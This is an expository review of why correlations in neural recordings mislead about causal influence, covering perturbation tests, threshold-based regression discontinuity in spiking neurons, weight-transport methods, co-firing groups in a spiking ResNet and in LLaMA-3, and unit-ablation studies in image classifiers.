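Recordings can also fail to show whether a population generates its own fluctuations or follows an outside signal. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a network model to the activity of motor cortex. A wide range of connection strengths fitted almost equally well, from no connections between neurons, with outside input producing all the activity, to strong connections.

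A simple model shows why the two explanations can be impossible to separate. Let x be the population's activity and u an outside signal that drives it:

x(t + 1) = a · x(t) + u(t)

u(t + 1) = b · u(t) + noise

The number a sets how long activity persists within the population, and b sets how long the outside signal persists. Swapping a and b leaves the correlations in x the same at every lag. A population with a long memory and a brief input (a = 0.9, b = 0.2) therefore produces the same correlations as one with a short memory and a lasting input (a = 0.2, b = 0.9).

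A brief stimulation distinguishes the two populations. If an experimenter raises x by 1 and leaves u alone, the effect remaining after five steps is a⁵, which is 0.59 in the first population and 0.0003 in the second. The outside signal adds variation to each trial, but it is unrelated to the timing of the stimulation, so it averages out over many trials.

In *Responses to transient perturbation can distinguish intrinsic from latent criticality*, Crosser and Brinkman (2025) tested this idea in a simulated network of 15,625 spiking neurons. They could bring the network, its outside input, or both close to criticality. Fluctuations fade unusually slowly in this condition, which lies near the boundary between two kinds of collective activity.

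The correlations in the neurons' spiking faded slowly if either the network or its input was near criticality. To measure the network's own response, Crosser and Brinkman briefly raised or lowered the voltage of every neuron and averaged the recovery over 400 trials. The recovery was slow only when the network itself was near criticality. They measured only 25 neighbouring neurons, so the test did not require recording the whole network.

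The experiment would be harder in a real brain. A network near criticality recovers slowly, which limits how many trials are practical. The simulation also gave the network and its input identical wiring, which is unrealistic. Because the stimulation acts on the whole population, the response shows whether the population sustains its own activity but not which neurons influence which.

### Connections inferred from strongly recurrent networks

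Strong connections within a network make individual influences harder to infer. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes how Das and Fiete tested this. They arranged simulated neurons in a ring, gave each the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, and then scaled all the connections up or down, which changed the strength of the recurrence but not the wiring pattern.

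When connections were strong, the network generated patterns of activity that made many unconnected neurons correlate, and a wide range of inference methods wrongly inferred connections from these correlations. An ideal method would explain the correlations through the true connections. If a method's model is slightly wrong, the true connections leave some of the correlation unexplained, and the method adds connections that don't exist to account for it.

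Das and Fiete's remedy is to disturb the network. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) recommends suppressing activity with a simple input and recording shortly afterwards, while the network is still far from its usual state. The experimenter doesn't have to stimulate neurons individually or track a complicated pattern of stimulation. Das and Fiete suggest that even simple correlations from such data could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. This approach still infers the connections from recordings, but it needs an intervention to make the recordings informative.

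Better statistical methods may also help. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) trained a model to predict future spikes while learning the connections between neurons, with extra nodes to represent unrecorded neurons. On simulated ring networks, the method recovered the connections more accurately than standard methods and produced fewer false ones. It also inferred connections among mouse neurons that track head direction, and these agreed with the theory that such neurons form a ring. This agreement supports the method, but less strongly than a correct prediction of the effects of stimulating those neurons would.

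### Conditions for a successful prediction

Independent noise helps because it creates the comparisons that ordinary activity lacks. An earlier version of the ring study, Das and Fiete's *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, suggests injecting strong noise for this reason. But more noise isn't always better. In Chen and Yang's simulations, the inferred connections matched the true ones best when the connections were strong and the noise was weak. The noise needs to be strong enough to make the units vary separately, but not so strong that it hides their effects on each other.

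Recording every unit protects against hidden common drivers, but the twins show that it isn't enough to predict the effect of stimulation, and the monkey experiment shows that it isn't always necessary. Electrode arrays typically record less than 1% of the neurons in a circuit. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that unrecorded activity causes systematic errors when it is correlated over time, and that these errors are larger when the recorded neurons affect one another more strongly.

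Weak recurrence may be rare in the brain. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* fitted a network model to recorded activity and needed a recurrence strength of about 0.82 to match the variances and covariances. A version with a strength of 0.1 could match some of these statistics but not all. If this model is right, the errors Das and Fiete describe are a practical concern for cortical recordings.

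The choice of stimulation also matters, because a model is most reliable for states similar to those in the recordings. The weak pulses in the monkey experiment excited clusters of neighbouring neurons, which often fire together anyway, so their effects may have been easier to predict than those of stimulating a single neuron. *Mapping effective connectivity* had similar success predicting the effects of stimulating much larger groups of neurons. It trained an artificial network on brain scans of people at rest, then simulated stimulating each region of that network. The resulting patterns strongly resembled the spread of real electrical stimulation between areas of cortex.

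A researcher can partly check whether recordings can predict the effect of a planned stimulation by measuring how much the recorded activity varies in the same pattern. In the two-unit example, the difference between the units never varies, so the recordings contain no information about the effect of raising unit 1 alone. If the activity often varies in the planned pattern, the model has relevant data to learn from, but a hidden common driver may still have caused that variation.

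## Comparing moments when a neuron barely fires and barely does not

A hidden common driver does not bias a comparison between moments when it is in the same state. Lansdell and Kording (2023), in *Neural spiking for causal inference and learning*, describe a way to find such moments in a spiking neuron's ordinary activity, without stimulating or silencing anything. They first posted the idea in *Spiking allows neurons to estimate their causal effect* (2018), so some work that builds on it predates the 2023 paper.

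They start with a network that receives a reward, a number that measures how well it has just performed. Comparing the average reward when one neuron spikes with the average when it doesn't gives a confounded estimate of how its spikes affect the reward, because the neuron tends to spike when many others do. Adding spikes at random would remove the confounding but can make the network perform worse.

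### The jump at the threshold

Economists use a method called *regression discontinuity* for similar problems. In the Mexican programme PROGRESA, households in selected villages qualified for cash transfers if their score on a poverty index passed a cutoff. Families just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, so a sudden change in school enrolment there is good evidence that the transfers affected enrolment. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Under Interference* (Dal Torrione, Arduini and Forastiere, 2024) estimates that eligibility raised enrolment by about 7 percentage points.

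A neuron's spiking threshold can serve as the cutoff. The rest of the network is in nearly the same state whether the input falls just short of the threshold or just exceeds it, so if the reward jumps at the threshold, the spike is the likely cause.

The method needs a measure of how close the neuron came to spiking. Voltage doesn't work well, because it resets after a spike and no longer shows how strong the input was. Lansdell and Kording use the *input drive*, which adds up the incoming current with a leak, as the voltage does, but never resets. They divide time into 50-millisecond windows and take the highest drive in each, Z. The neuron spikes if Z reaches the threshold θ. With R for the reward and p for a small margin, the estimated effect of spiking is

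β = E[R | θ ≤ Z < θ + p] − E[R | θ − p < Z < θ]

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a spike adds 2 to the reward. Other neurons receive the same input and add 10Z, so the reward is 2 + 10Z with a spike and 10Z without one. The table shows the estimate for different choices of moments, assuming the drive is spread evenly within each margin.

| Moments compared | Mean drive with a spike | Mean drive without a spike | Estimated effect |
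|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| Within 0.1 of the threshold | 1.05 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Within 0.02 of the threshold | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2.2 |

A narrower margin reduces the bias but leaves fewer windows to average. Suppose a recording of about eight minutes has 10,000 windows, with 500 on each side of the threshold that fall within 0.1 of it. If the reward also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of 3.0 has a standard error of about 0.3. With the narrower margin, only about 100 windows remain on each side, and the standard error rises to 0.7.

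One way to use a wider margin is to fit a straight line to the reward on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. In this example, the lines account for everything the other neurons contribute, and the gap is exactly 2.

### Comparison with a spike-triggered average

An ordinary spike-triggered average uses every spike, not just those near the threshold. If the neuron spikes in a fraction q of windows, the spike-triggered average of the reward is

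E[R | spike] − E[R] = (1 − q) · (E[R | spike] − E[R | no spike])

The spike-triggered average therefore equals the confounded comparison multiplied by the fraction of windows without a spike. If the neuron spikes in 15% of windows, the example gives 0.85 × 9.0, or 7.65, nearly four times the true effect of 2. A longer recording would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true effect.

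R can also be the later activity of any other unit, so repeating the calculation for every unit gives a map with the same layout as a correlational map. The cortical neuron with no outgoing connections would, at its threshold, produce no jump in activity in the rest of the cortex, even though its correlational map could pass the shuffling and held-out tests.

### What the method assumes

The adjustment formula doesn't work for this comparison because at any given drive the neuron either always spikes or never does, which violates positivity. Dal Torrione and colleagues note the same lack of overlap in regression discontinuity generally, and rely on continuity instead. This requires the average outcome with the treatment and the average outcome without it to each change smoothly across the cutoff. There must also be cases close to the cutoff, and their density must not jump there.

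Lansdell and Kording make the corresponding assumptions for a neuron. The drive must vary continuously, and apart from the jump, the expected reward near the threshold must be roughly constant or linear on each side. They also treat separate windows as approximately independent, which is reasonable when firing is irregular. They further assume that the summary values for each window form a valid causal model of the network, which they call a strong assumption that needs more rigorous support.

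### Simulations with correlated inputs

Lansdell and Kording first simulated two leaky integrate-and-fire neurons whose input noise had correlation c. With a wide margin and strongly correlated noise, the estimate was biased, much like the plain comparison of spiking and silence. Narrowing the margin removed the bias but made the estimates more variable. Fitting straight lines kept the estimates accurate over wider margins. The method worked best when neurons fired irregularly and at low rates.

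They then used the estimates to adjust the neurons' input weights and raise the reward. When the noise was almost uncorrelated (c = 0.01), the plain comparison took a more direct path to the best weights than the threshold method did. At c = 0.5, the plain comparison converged slowly or not at all, while the threshold method still succeeded.

In larger simulations with a single layer of neurons, the plain comparison's error varied more than a thousandfold as the correlation c changed. The threshold method's error stayed roughly constant until c reached 0.99, where the method failed. At low correlations the plain comparison was more accurate, presumably because it uses all the data. Both methods' errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, and with a thousand neurons the threshold estimates no longer pointed reliably in the direction that would improve the reward.

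These results are encouraging, but Lansdell and Kording took their "true" effects from the plain comparison in simulations with uncorrelated noise. The reward depended nonlinearly on the neurons' combined activity, so one neuron's effect could change with the noise correlation. Forcing and blocking spikes in the correlated network would have tested the estimates more directly.

### Estimating connection strengths

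Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, used the threshold comparison to estimate the strength of connections. They wanted to make backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, more plausible as a model of the brain. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the activity forwards. In a brain, separate backward connections would have to match the forward ones, and it is unclear how they could. This is called the weight transport problem.

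The simulation started a 30-millisecond window whenever a neuron's voltage came close to the threshold. It recorded the highest drive in the window and the average change in the signal coming back from a downstream neuron. It then fitted a line on each side of the threshold and used the rescaled gap between the lines as the backward weight.

They tested the method on four sets of images. A spiking network estimated the backward weights for the last three layers, and a non-spiking network used those weights to learn to classify the images. Accuracy was close to that of backpropagation and substantially better than with fixed random backward weights. On one of the image sets, the signs of the backward weights also matched those of the forward weights more often than with an earlier alignment method.

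This is weaker evidence that the method can overcome natural confounding. To keep the neurons' firing sparse and uncorrelated while estimating the weights, Guerguiev and colleagues drove a randomly chosen 20% of the neurons in a layer, each with its own random input, and changed the selection every 100 milliseconds. The random input was an intervention that removed much of the confounding.

In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) asked whether larger networks could learn from estimated weights. They used a rule that pulls backward weights towards the forward ones and added random noise to represent estimation errors, without simulating spikes. Without the noise, an 18-layer network classified ImageNet photographs with 69.84% accuracy, compared with 70.06% for backpropagation. Learning was also robust to the noise, but the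 noise averaged zero, so the test covered imprecise estimates and not the consistent bias that confounding can cause.

### Later methods based on spike timing

More recent methods estimate connections from spike times without comparing moments around a threshold. Ahmad, Ambrogioni and van Gerven (2020), in *Overcoming the Weight Transport Problem via Spike-Timing-Dependent Weight Inference*, report that spike timing alone gave better estimates than existing biologically plausible methods.

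*Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of neurons that connect to each other in both directions. If both connections are excitatory and the one from X to Y is stronger, Y tends to fire sooner after X than X does after Y. The paper's rule adjusts one connection until the timing is symmetrical, which happens when the two strengths match. On three image datasets, the rule aligned the weights better than the threshold method and gave slightly higher accuracy.

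This doesn't mean timing is generally a better guide to influence. An input that reaches two similar neurons at the same time should affect both sides of the timing comparison equally and cancel out, but one that reaches them after different delays could look like an unequal connection. The rule also changes the connection as it measures it, which isn't possible with a finished recording.

In *Synaptic Classification via Spike-Triggered Extrapolation*, De Santis (2026) matches moments just after a spike instead of just before one. In the model studied, a neuron's voltage returns to zero after each spike, whatever the rest of the network has been doing. The method measures how often neuron Y fires again within a short interval after its reset. It compares this with how often Y fires within an interval of the same length after a spike from neuron X, using only X's spikes that came soon after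 Y's reset. If Y fires at 10 spikes per second after a reset and a spike from X doubles that rate, Y's chance of firing within 5 milliseconds is about 5% after a reset and 10% after a spike from X.

A shorter interval gives other neurons less time to interfere but contains fewer spikes to count. De Santis therefore measures over longer intervals and extrapolates to an interval of zero. In simulated networks of up to 60 neurons, this method used the spikes of two neurons at a time to correctly classify connections as excitatory, inhibitory or absent, without needing the neurons' input drive. However, it assumes a complete reset and that Y's firing rate depends only on the spikes Y has received since then. An outside input that drove both X and Y would violate the second assumption.

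Another method from economics, *difference in differences*, compares changes over time. Lepperød and colleagues apply it to recordings made during stimulation. Suppose Y's chance of firing rises from 0.10 to 0.30 on trials where X responds to the stimulation, and from 0.08 to 0.20 on trials where it doesn't. The estimated effect of X is the difference between the two rises, 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. This removes any constant difference between the two kinds of trial, but it assumes that Y's activity would have changed equally in both if X had stayed silent.

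### Neurons that reach threshold together

The threshold comparison can remain valid even when other neurons affect the outcome. Dal Torrione and colleagues prove that when people affect one another, the usual jump at the cutoff still measures the average direct effect of a person's own treatment. The same reasoning applies to neurons whose drives vary separately, because the other neurons are about equally likely to fire whether one neuron's drive is just above or just below its threshold.

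The comparison fails if another neuron reaches its threshold at the same moments. Suppose neuron 1 has no effect, while a spike from neuron 2 adds 2 to the reward. Both have a threshold of 1, and the difference between their drives is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. With a margin of 0.1, neuron 2 fires in 92% of the moments when neuron 1 is just above its threshold and 8% of those when it is just below. The estimated effect of neuron 1 is therefore about 1.7. Reducing the margin to 0.002 lowers this to 0.08, but leaves only a fiftieth as many moments to compare. If the two drives are always identical, narrowing the margin does not reduce the error.

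This may explain why the method failed at c = 0.99. *Regression Discontinuity Design with Spillovers* (2024) similarly concludes that when people's treatment affects their neighbours, what the jump measures depends on the range of these effects relative to the margin.

The method is also poorly suited to finding the joint effect of a group of neurons. If the neurons are redundant, each one's jump can be small. Testing three neurons together requires windows in which all three are near threshold. If each is near threshold in 10% of windows, independently of the others, only about 10 windows in 10,000 qualify.

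### Effects away from the threshold

The estimate applies only to moments when the neuron is close to spiking. When the input is much stronger, downstream neurons may already be firing as fast as they can, so a spike may add nothing. A neuron could therefore have a clear effect at its threshold even though silencing it during strong input would change very little.

The input drive is also hard to measure in a living brain. Electrodes outside a cell detect its spikes but not how close it came to firing at other times. Real thresholds can also shift with recent activity. Lansdell and Kording obtained similar learning results in a simulation where some neurons had shifting thresholds, but an outside observer who didn't know the current threshold could put moments on the wrong side of it and blur the jump.

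In most artificial networks, the input to every unit is easy to record, but there is no jump to measure because the usual activation function rises gradually from zero. Choosing a threshold for "firing" doesn't create a jump. Suppose the network's output is 10 times a unit's activity and we count activity above 0.5 as firing. Activities of 0.501 and 0.499 give outputs of 5.01 and 4.99, and the difference vanishes as both activities approach 0.5. The method would estimate an effect of zero, although lowering the unit's activity from 0.5 to 0 would reduce the output by 5.

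## Correlated groups of units in a spiking image classifier and in language models

Some artificial networks use spikes, so researchers can apply methods from brain recording to them directly. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) describes groups of units in such a network whose joint activity predicts when another unit will fire. Based on recordings and the network's wiring, the researchers see these groups as computational modules that pass information from layer to layer. They did not silence any of the groups.

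### The network and its spikes

The network is a spiking version of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. It has 11.2 million parameters, and its units are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and it classified 72.18% of the test photographs correctly.

The network processes each photograph for four time steps, and at each step a unit either spikes or stays silent, so the 10,000 test photographs give 40,000 steps of data per unit. The researchers sampled about 8,000 units in each layer they examined and left out the roughly 9.5% that almost never fired. Firing was sparse, at about 0.07 spikes per unit per photograph.

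### The spike time tiling coefficient

To measure how closely two units fired together, the researchers used the spike time tiling coefficient, which Cutts and Eglen (2014), in *Detecting Pairwise Correlations in Spike Trains*, introduced for recordings from the retina. For units A and B, it is

STTC = ½ · [(P_A − T_B) / (1 − P_A·T_B) + (P_B − T_A) / (1 − P_B·T_A)]

P_A is the share of A's spikes that fall within a chosen time window around any spike from B. T_B is the share of the recording that falls within those windows, which is what P_A would be by chance. P_B and T_A are the same quantities with the units swapped. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when the units fire together as often as chance predicts.

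The spiking classifier study used a window of zero, so two spikes coincide only if they occur at the same step, and T_B is the fraction of steps in which B fires. Suppose A fires in 10% of steps, B in 20%, and both in 5%. Half of A's spikes coincide with one of B's, compared with 20% by chance, so the first term is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.33. A quarter of B's spikes coincide with one of A's, compared with 10% by chance, so the second term is (0.25 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.025), or 0.15. The coefficient is the average of the two terms, 0.24.

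Cutts and Eglen wanted to replace the correlation index, an older measure that depends on how often neurons fire. With a window of 50 milliseconds on either side, two identical trains of randomly timed spikes have an index of about 11 if they average one spike per second, but about 101 if they average one every ten seconds. The tiling coefficient is 1 in both cases. Cutts and Eglen compared it blindly with 33 other measures, and only three of those also had all the properties they considered necessary.

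The coefficient has no direction, because swapping A and B gives the same value.

### From correlated pairs to groups

The researchers next had to decide which correlations were larger than chance would produce. They used random shifts, as in the retinal studies, and moved any spikes that ran off the end of the record back to the beginning. For each pair, they recalculated the coefficient after each of 150 shifts and computed

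z = (real coefficient − mean of the shifted ones) / standard deviation of the shifted ones

A unit's group consists of all the units in the previous layer that are positively correlated with it, with z above 4. About 7.8% of pairs met this threshold between the first layers, 7% between the middle layers and 13.9% between the last ones. With about 7,500 active units in a layer, a typical group therefore has about 500 to 1,000 members.

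Chance accounts for very few of these pairs. If the shifted values follow a bell curve, only about 1 in 30,000 unrelated pairs would exceed a z of 4. But even a very weak correlation can reach that threshold. With 40,000 independent steps, the shifted values would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so a coefficient of 0.02 would be enough. The four steps of one photograph are not independent, so the coefficient needed is probably somewhat higher.

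After the shift, the two units' responses no longer come from the same photograph, so one unit's response to a dog might be paired with the other's response to a bus. A high z therefore rules out accidental alignment, but two units that respond to similar photographs will get a high z whether or not one affects the other. The researchers compare these correlations to what neuroscientists call "signal correlations", which arise because cells respond to similar stimuli. A stricter control would swap one unit's responses only between photographs of the same class, which would show whether the correlation goes beyond a shared response to that class.

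### Rare bursts of co-firing

For each unit, which we can call the target, the researchers counted how many group members fired at each step. They then plotted the target's chance of firing against this count, k. The result often resembled a rectified line:

P(target fires | k) ≈ max(0, b · (k − k₀))

The chance stays near zero until k reaches k₀ and then climbs with slope b. The researchers found a similar curve in recordings from mouse visual cortex.

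The rectified line fits some layers better than others. When checking whether the slopes were stable, the researchers excluded units for which the line explained 80% or less of the variation. This removed 2,424 units in the early layer, 5,946 in the middle layer and 11 in the final layer. The line therefore seems to describe nearly all units in the final layer but only a minority in the middle layer.

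Targets with larger groups had shallower slopes. Dividing k by N^α, where N is the size of the group, made the curves for groups of different sizes roughly coincide. In the final layers α was 0.95, so the response depended roughly on the proportion of the group that fired. In the middle layers, where α was 0.6, a group twice as large needed only about 1.5 times as many active members to produce the same response.

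On average, a target's chance of firing began to rise steeply only in the 8% of steps with the most co-firing, when about 16% of the group fired together. For the final-layer units that carried the most information about a class, the photographs at these steps were also more likely to belong to the unit's preferred class or a similar one.

The slopes were consistent across four batches of test photographs. This test is weaker than it could have been because the researchers had used all four batches to choose the groups.

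### Predicting from the count alone

The researchers also tested whether it matters which members of a group fire. They trained four kinds of statistical classifier to predict whether a target would fire at each time step. One version of each classifier received only the number of active members, and another received each member's spikes separately. The separate spikes improved the predictions only slightly, and the researchers suggest that the amount of co-firing may matter more than which members fire.

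This conclusion is reasonable about prediction but can be badly wrong about influence. Suppose a target's group has 100 members, only 10 of which connect to the target. The target fires whenever at least two of those 10 fire. When some shared state is on, each member fires with probability 0.5, independently of the others. When the state is off, no member fires.

| Members silenced | Average number firing when the state is on | Target's chance of firing when the state is on |
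|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 98.9% |
| The 90 unconnected members | 5 | 98.9% |
| The 10 connected members | 45 | 0% |

In ordinary recordings, the number of members that fire predicts the target's firing almost perfectly. About 50 fire when the state is on and none when it is off, so the count alone is enough to predict the target correctly in 98.9% of the steps with the state on and in all the steps with it off. Knowing which members fired raises the 98.9% to 100%. But the effect of an intervention depends on which members are silenced. Silencing 90 of them leaves the target's firing unchanged, while silencing the other 10 stops it.

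In a trained network, the target's input also depends on which units spike, because their connections have different weights. A spike pushes the target towards its threshold if the weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. If the spike count still predicts the target almost as well as the individual spikes do, one likely reason is that every spike in the group indicates the same thing in the photograph. Many members may also help to drive the target, but the prediction test can't distinguish that causal influence from the shared signal.

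### Group members with no connection to the target

Some members of a correlated group can't directly influence the target because the network doesn't connect them to it. A convolutional unit receives input from a small patch of positions in the previous layer, typically 3 by 3 in a ResNet-18, across all channels. In the early layers, which have 64 channels, the researchers sampled 11 by 11 positions from each channel, so a target can connect to at most 9 of 121 positions, or about 7% of the sampled units. In the final layers, each channel has only 4 by 4 positions, so a target can connect to as many as 9 of 16, or 56%.

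For each group, the researchers calculated what share of the units connected directly to the target were in the group, and did the same for units not connected directly to it. In the early and middle layers, the share was higher among connected units. In the final layers, the two shares were about the same, so a direct connection made little difference to whether a unit was in the group.

An unconnected member has exactly zero causal influence on its target, because its signal would have to travel sideways within a layer or back from a later one, and this network has no such routes. No ablation is needed to show this. Like the bystander A in the worked example, the unconnected member fires with the target because both depend on something earlier. For instance, a striped pattern that covers most of a photograph will activate stripe-detecting units at many positions, including some outside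 the target's patch.

The researchers attribute the unconnected members' correlations to features the network learned during training, partly through indirect connections. Any such indirect connection must run from a common source in an earlier layer to both units. The researchers also regard these members as a strength of the method, because they reveal coordinated firing that could not be found from the wiring alone. Including them helps describe the state of the network, but it means the full group is not a list of the target's inputs.

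Group members connected to the target may influence it, but a high correlation doesn't show that a member's influence is large. Across all pairs, the correlation coefficient tended to rise with connection weight, but this relationship was somewhat weaker among the significant positive pairs that make up the groups. A member with a small connection weight can still correlate highly with the target if both respond to the same photographs.

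Cortical recordings have the same problem. *State-Dependent Organization of Microscale Functional Circuitry in Visual Cortex* (2026) compared activity in mouse visual cortex with the wiring visible under an electron microscope. Neuron pairs linked by lagged correlation were only 1.6 times as likely to have a synaptic connection as unlinked pairs. The ratio was 1.1 for Granger causality and 3.6 for a newer causal-inference method designed for neural recordings.

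### Layer order in place of time

The coefficient uses a zero time window, so it measures only firing at the same step. The groups appear to lead their targets only because the researchers chose to compare each layer with the one before it. As in a transformer, layer order rules out only influence from the target back onto its group.

The zero window can also miss real influence. Because a unit's voltage carries over between steps, a spike at step 1 can help trigger the target at step 2. If the two units rarely fire at the same step, their coefficient could be low even though the connection is strong. The researchers plan to examine how using four steps per photograph affects the coefficient.

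### Permuted weights and altered photographs

To test whether the groups depend on what the network has learned, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the analysis. In the early and middle layers, the distribution of coefficients and the number of significant pairs stayed about the same. But the characteristic response curves disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. The researchers conclude that learning shapes the groups and that the groups are a meaningful substrate for passing on information.

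The unchanged number of significant pairs matters more for interpreting correlational maps, because it means that a significant correlation isn't a sign that a network has learned to use a connection. A network with scrambled weights can't classify photographs, but its units still respond to the same photographs, which is enough to make many of them correlate.

The loss of the response curves is harder to interpret, because shuffling the weights also silenced most of the network. About 90% of units were active in the trained network, but after the shuffle fewer than 40% remained active in one of the layer pairs tested and fewer than 10% in another. Deep layers may have failed to form groups because so few spikes reached them. A control that adjusted the thresholds after the shuffle to keep firing rates normal would separate the effect of learning from the effect of low activity.

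The researchers also altered the photographs. Mixing each one with nine parts of random noise lowered firing rates and disrupted the response curves. In the final layers, bursts of co-firing became rarer and occurred mostly with photographs unrelated to the target's preferred class. Adversarial changes, tiny alterations calculated to make a classifier fail, had less effect on the curves of units that carried a lot of information about the class. Both kinds of alteration change the input, so they affect the target through the group's connected members and through every other unit in the target's patch. They show that the relationship between group and target depends on the kind of photograph, but they do not show how much of the target's firing the group causes.

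The researchers list "causal perturbations" as the key next step for finding out what particular groups do. Such an experiment would take little computing time, since all their recordings, including those with altered photographs, took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. For a given target, it would need three more runs through the test photographs: one with the target's connected members silenced, one with its unconnected members silenced, and one with an equally large random set of units silenced. Because of the wiring, silencing the unconnected members would leave the target unchanged, so the open question is how much the connected ones contribute.

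### Averaging activity around a word

In a language model, researchers often know what is in the text, so they can average activity around a word instead of around a unit's firing. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues call this *population averaging* in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025). They borrow the term "chunking" from psychology, where it means how people group recurring material into familiar pieces, and propose that a trained network's activity contains recurring patterns that mirror its training data. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) extends the work to more models.

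To find the pattern for a word such as "cheese" in one layer, the method works as follows.

1. Record the activity of every unit at each place where the word ends.
2. Average each unit's activity over these places.
3. Keep the units whose activity stays within a fixed tolerance of their average at every one of these places. These units are the word's group, and their averages are its pattern, or "chunk".
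4. Find the largest distance between the group's activity and the pattern in the training text. In new text, classify the word as present if the group's activity is no farther from the pattern than this.

The researchers try 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and keep the one that best separates the word from other text.

Unlike an event-triggered average, the calculation does not subtract each unit's overall mean, which affects which units join the group. If the tolerance is 0.1, a unit whose activity is always 0.5 qualifies for the "cheese" group because its activity doesn't vary, while a unit that is silent elsewhere but varies between 2 and 4 at "cheese" does not qualify, although it is far more informative. Membership alone therefore doesn't show that a unit is related to the word, even though the choice of tolerance improves the group's performance as a whole.

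The patterns are still good detectors. In LLaMA-3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, they detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors in every layer. They also outperformed single units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activity into more interpretable parts. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* reports reliable detection of the 100 most common English words in models of several designs.

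Wu and colleagues also shifted the average a step or two before or after the word, which roughly shows which units' activity leads the word and which lags it. Fewer units had a consistent pattern before the word than at the word or after it. A pattern that appears before the word doesn't necessarily help produce it, since it may only reflect the phrases that usually precede the word.

Averaging can also merge different contexts, as it merged separate patterns in the cortical example. Detection worked better in earlier layers, probably because later layers distinguish between different uses of the same word.

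### Which claims the researchers tested by intervention

The researchers also changed some of the patterns they had found, which the spiking study did not do. They either replaced a group's activity with a stored pattern, which they call *grafting*, or set it to zero, which they call *freezing*.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small recurrent network's state controls its next prediction | Grafting | The prediction changed to the expected letter |
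| Reusing an old state helps the network with a new word | Grafting during training | More accurate than an unaltered copy |
| A word's pattern steers LLaMA-3 towards that topic | Grafting | Example texts moved to the topic |
| LLaMA-3 needs the group to produce the word | Freezing | The model avoided the word in examples |
| Groups carry information about past and upcoming words | Detection only | Reliable detection |
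| Groups carry information about the structure of a story | Detection only | Patterns appeared in matching stories but not in controls |

The clearest results come from the small recurrent networks. One learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among other letters. Replacing its state with the one that normally follows A, then giving it B, led it to predict C. The corresponding changes for later letters produced D and E. The state holds everything the network remembers, so replacing it was almost bound to change the prediction. The more informative result is that each recurring state led to the particular prediction its label implied.

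The training experiment is less informative about learning. The network already knew the words ABCD and JKLMN and had to learn ABCDLMN. At the letter D, the researchers grafted in the state that normally follows J and K, which forced the network to predict L. An identical network without the graft did worse, but the graft had given the first network the right answer at the one point where the two old words join.

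In LLaMA-3, grafting the "cheese" pattern at one position in a prompt led the model to write about cheese, and freezing a word's group could make the model avoid the word even when the prompt called for it. These interventions support a causal role for the groups, which detection alone could not establish. But the evidence consists of example texts without success rates. The group may also include units that stay constant across all text, and setting those to zero could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to cheese. Freezing a random group of the same size, and checking whether the model can still write fluently about other things, would help show whether the effect is specific.

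All these experiments changed many units together, so they can't show how much each unit contributed to the effect. The same applies to *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that silencing certain networks of units, typically less than 2% of the total, significantly impaired language models. A few units in such a network could cause the whole effect, while the rest merely tend to be active at the same time.

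## Activity against contribution in small networks and image classifiers

The simplest way to find out how much each unit in a group matters is to silence them one at a time. Several studies of image classifiers did this between 2018 and 2020 to test whether a network relies on the units that respond most strongly to one class of image.

### Class selectivity and overall damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class. Let μ₁ be the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ its average for all other classes. Its *class selectivity* is

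(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit whose activation averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Selectivity is a correlational measure because it is calculated from recorded activity alone.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's errors increased. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

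The selectivity score can be low for a unit that carries a little information about many classes. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with mutual information, a measure that captures such information, and got similar results.

### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is an insensitive measure of what a unit does, because a unit may matter mainly for a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

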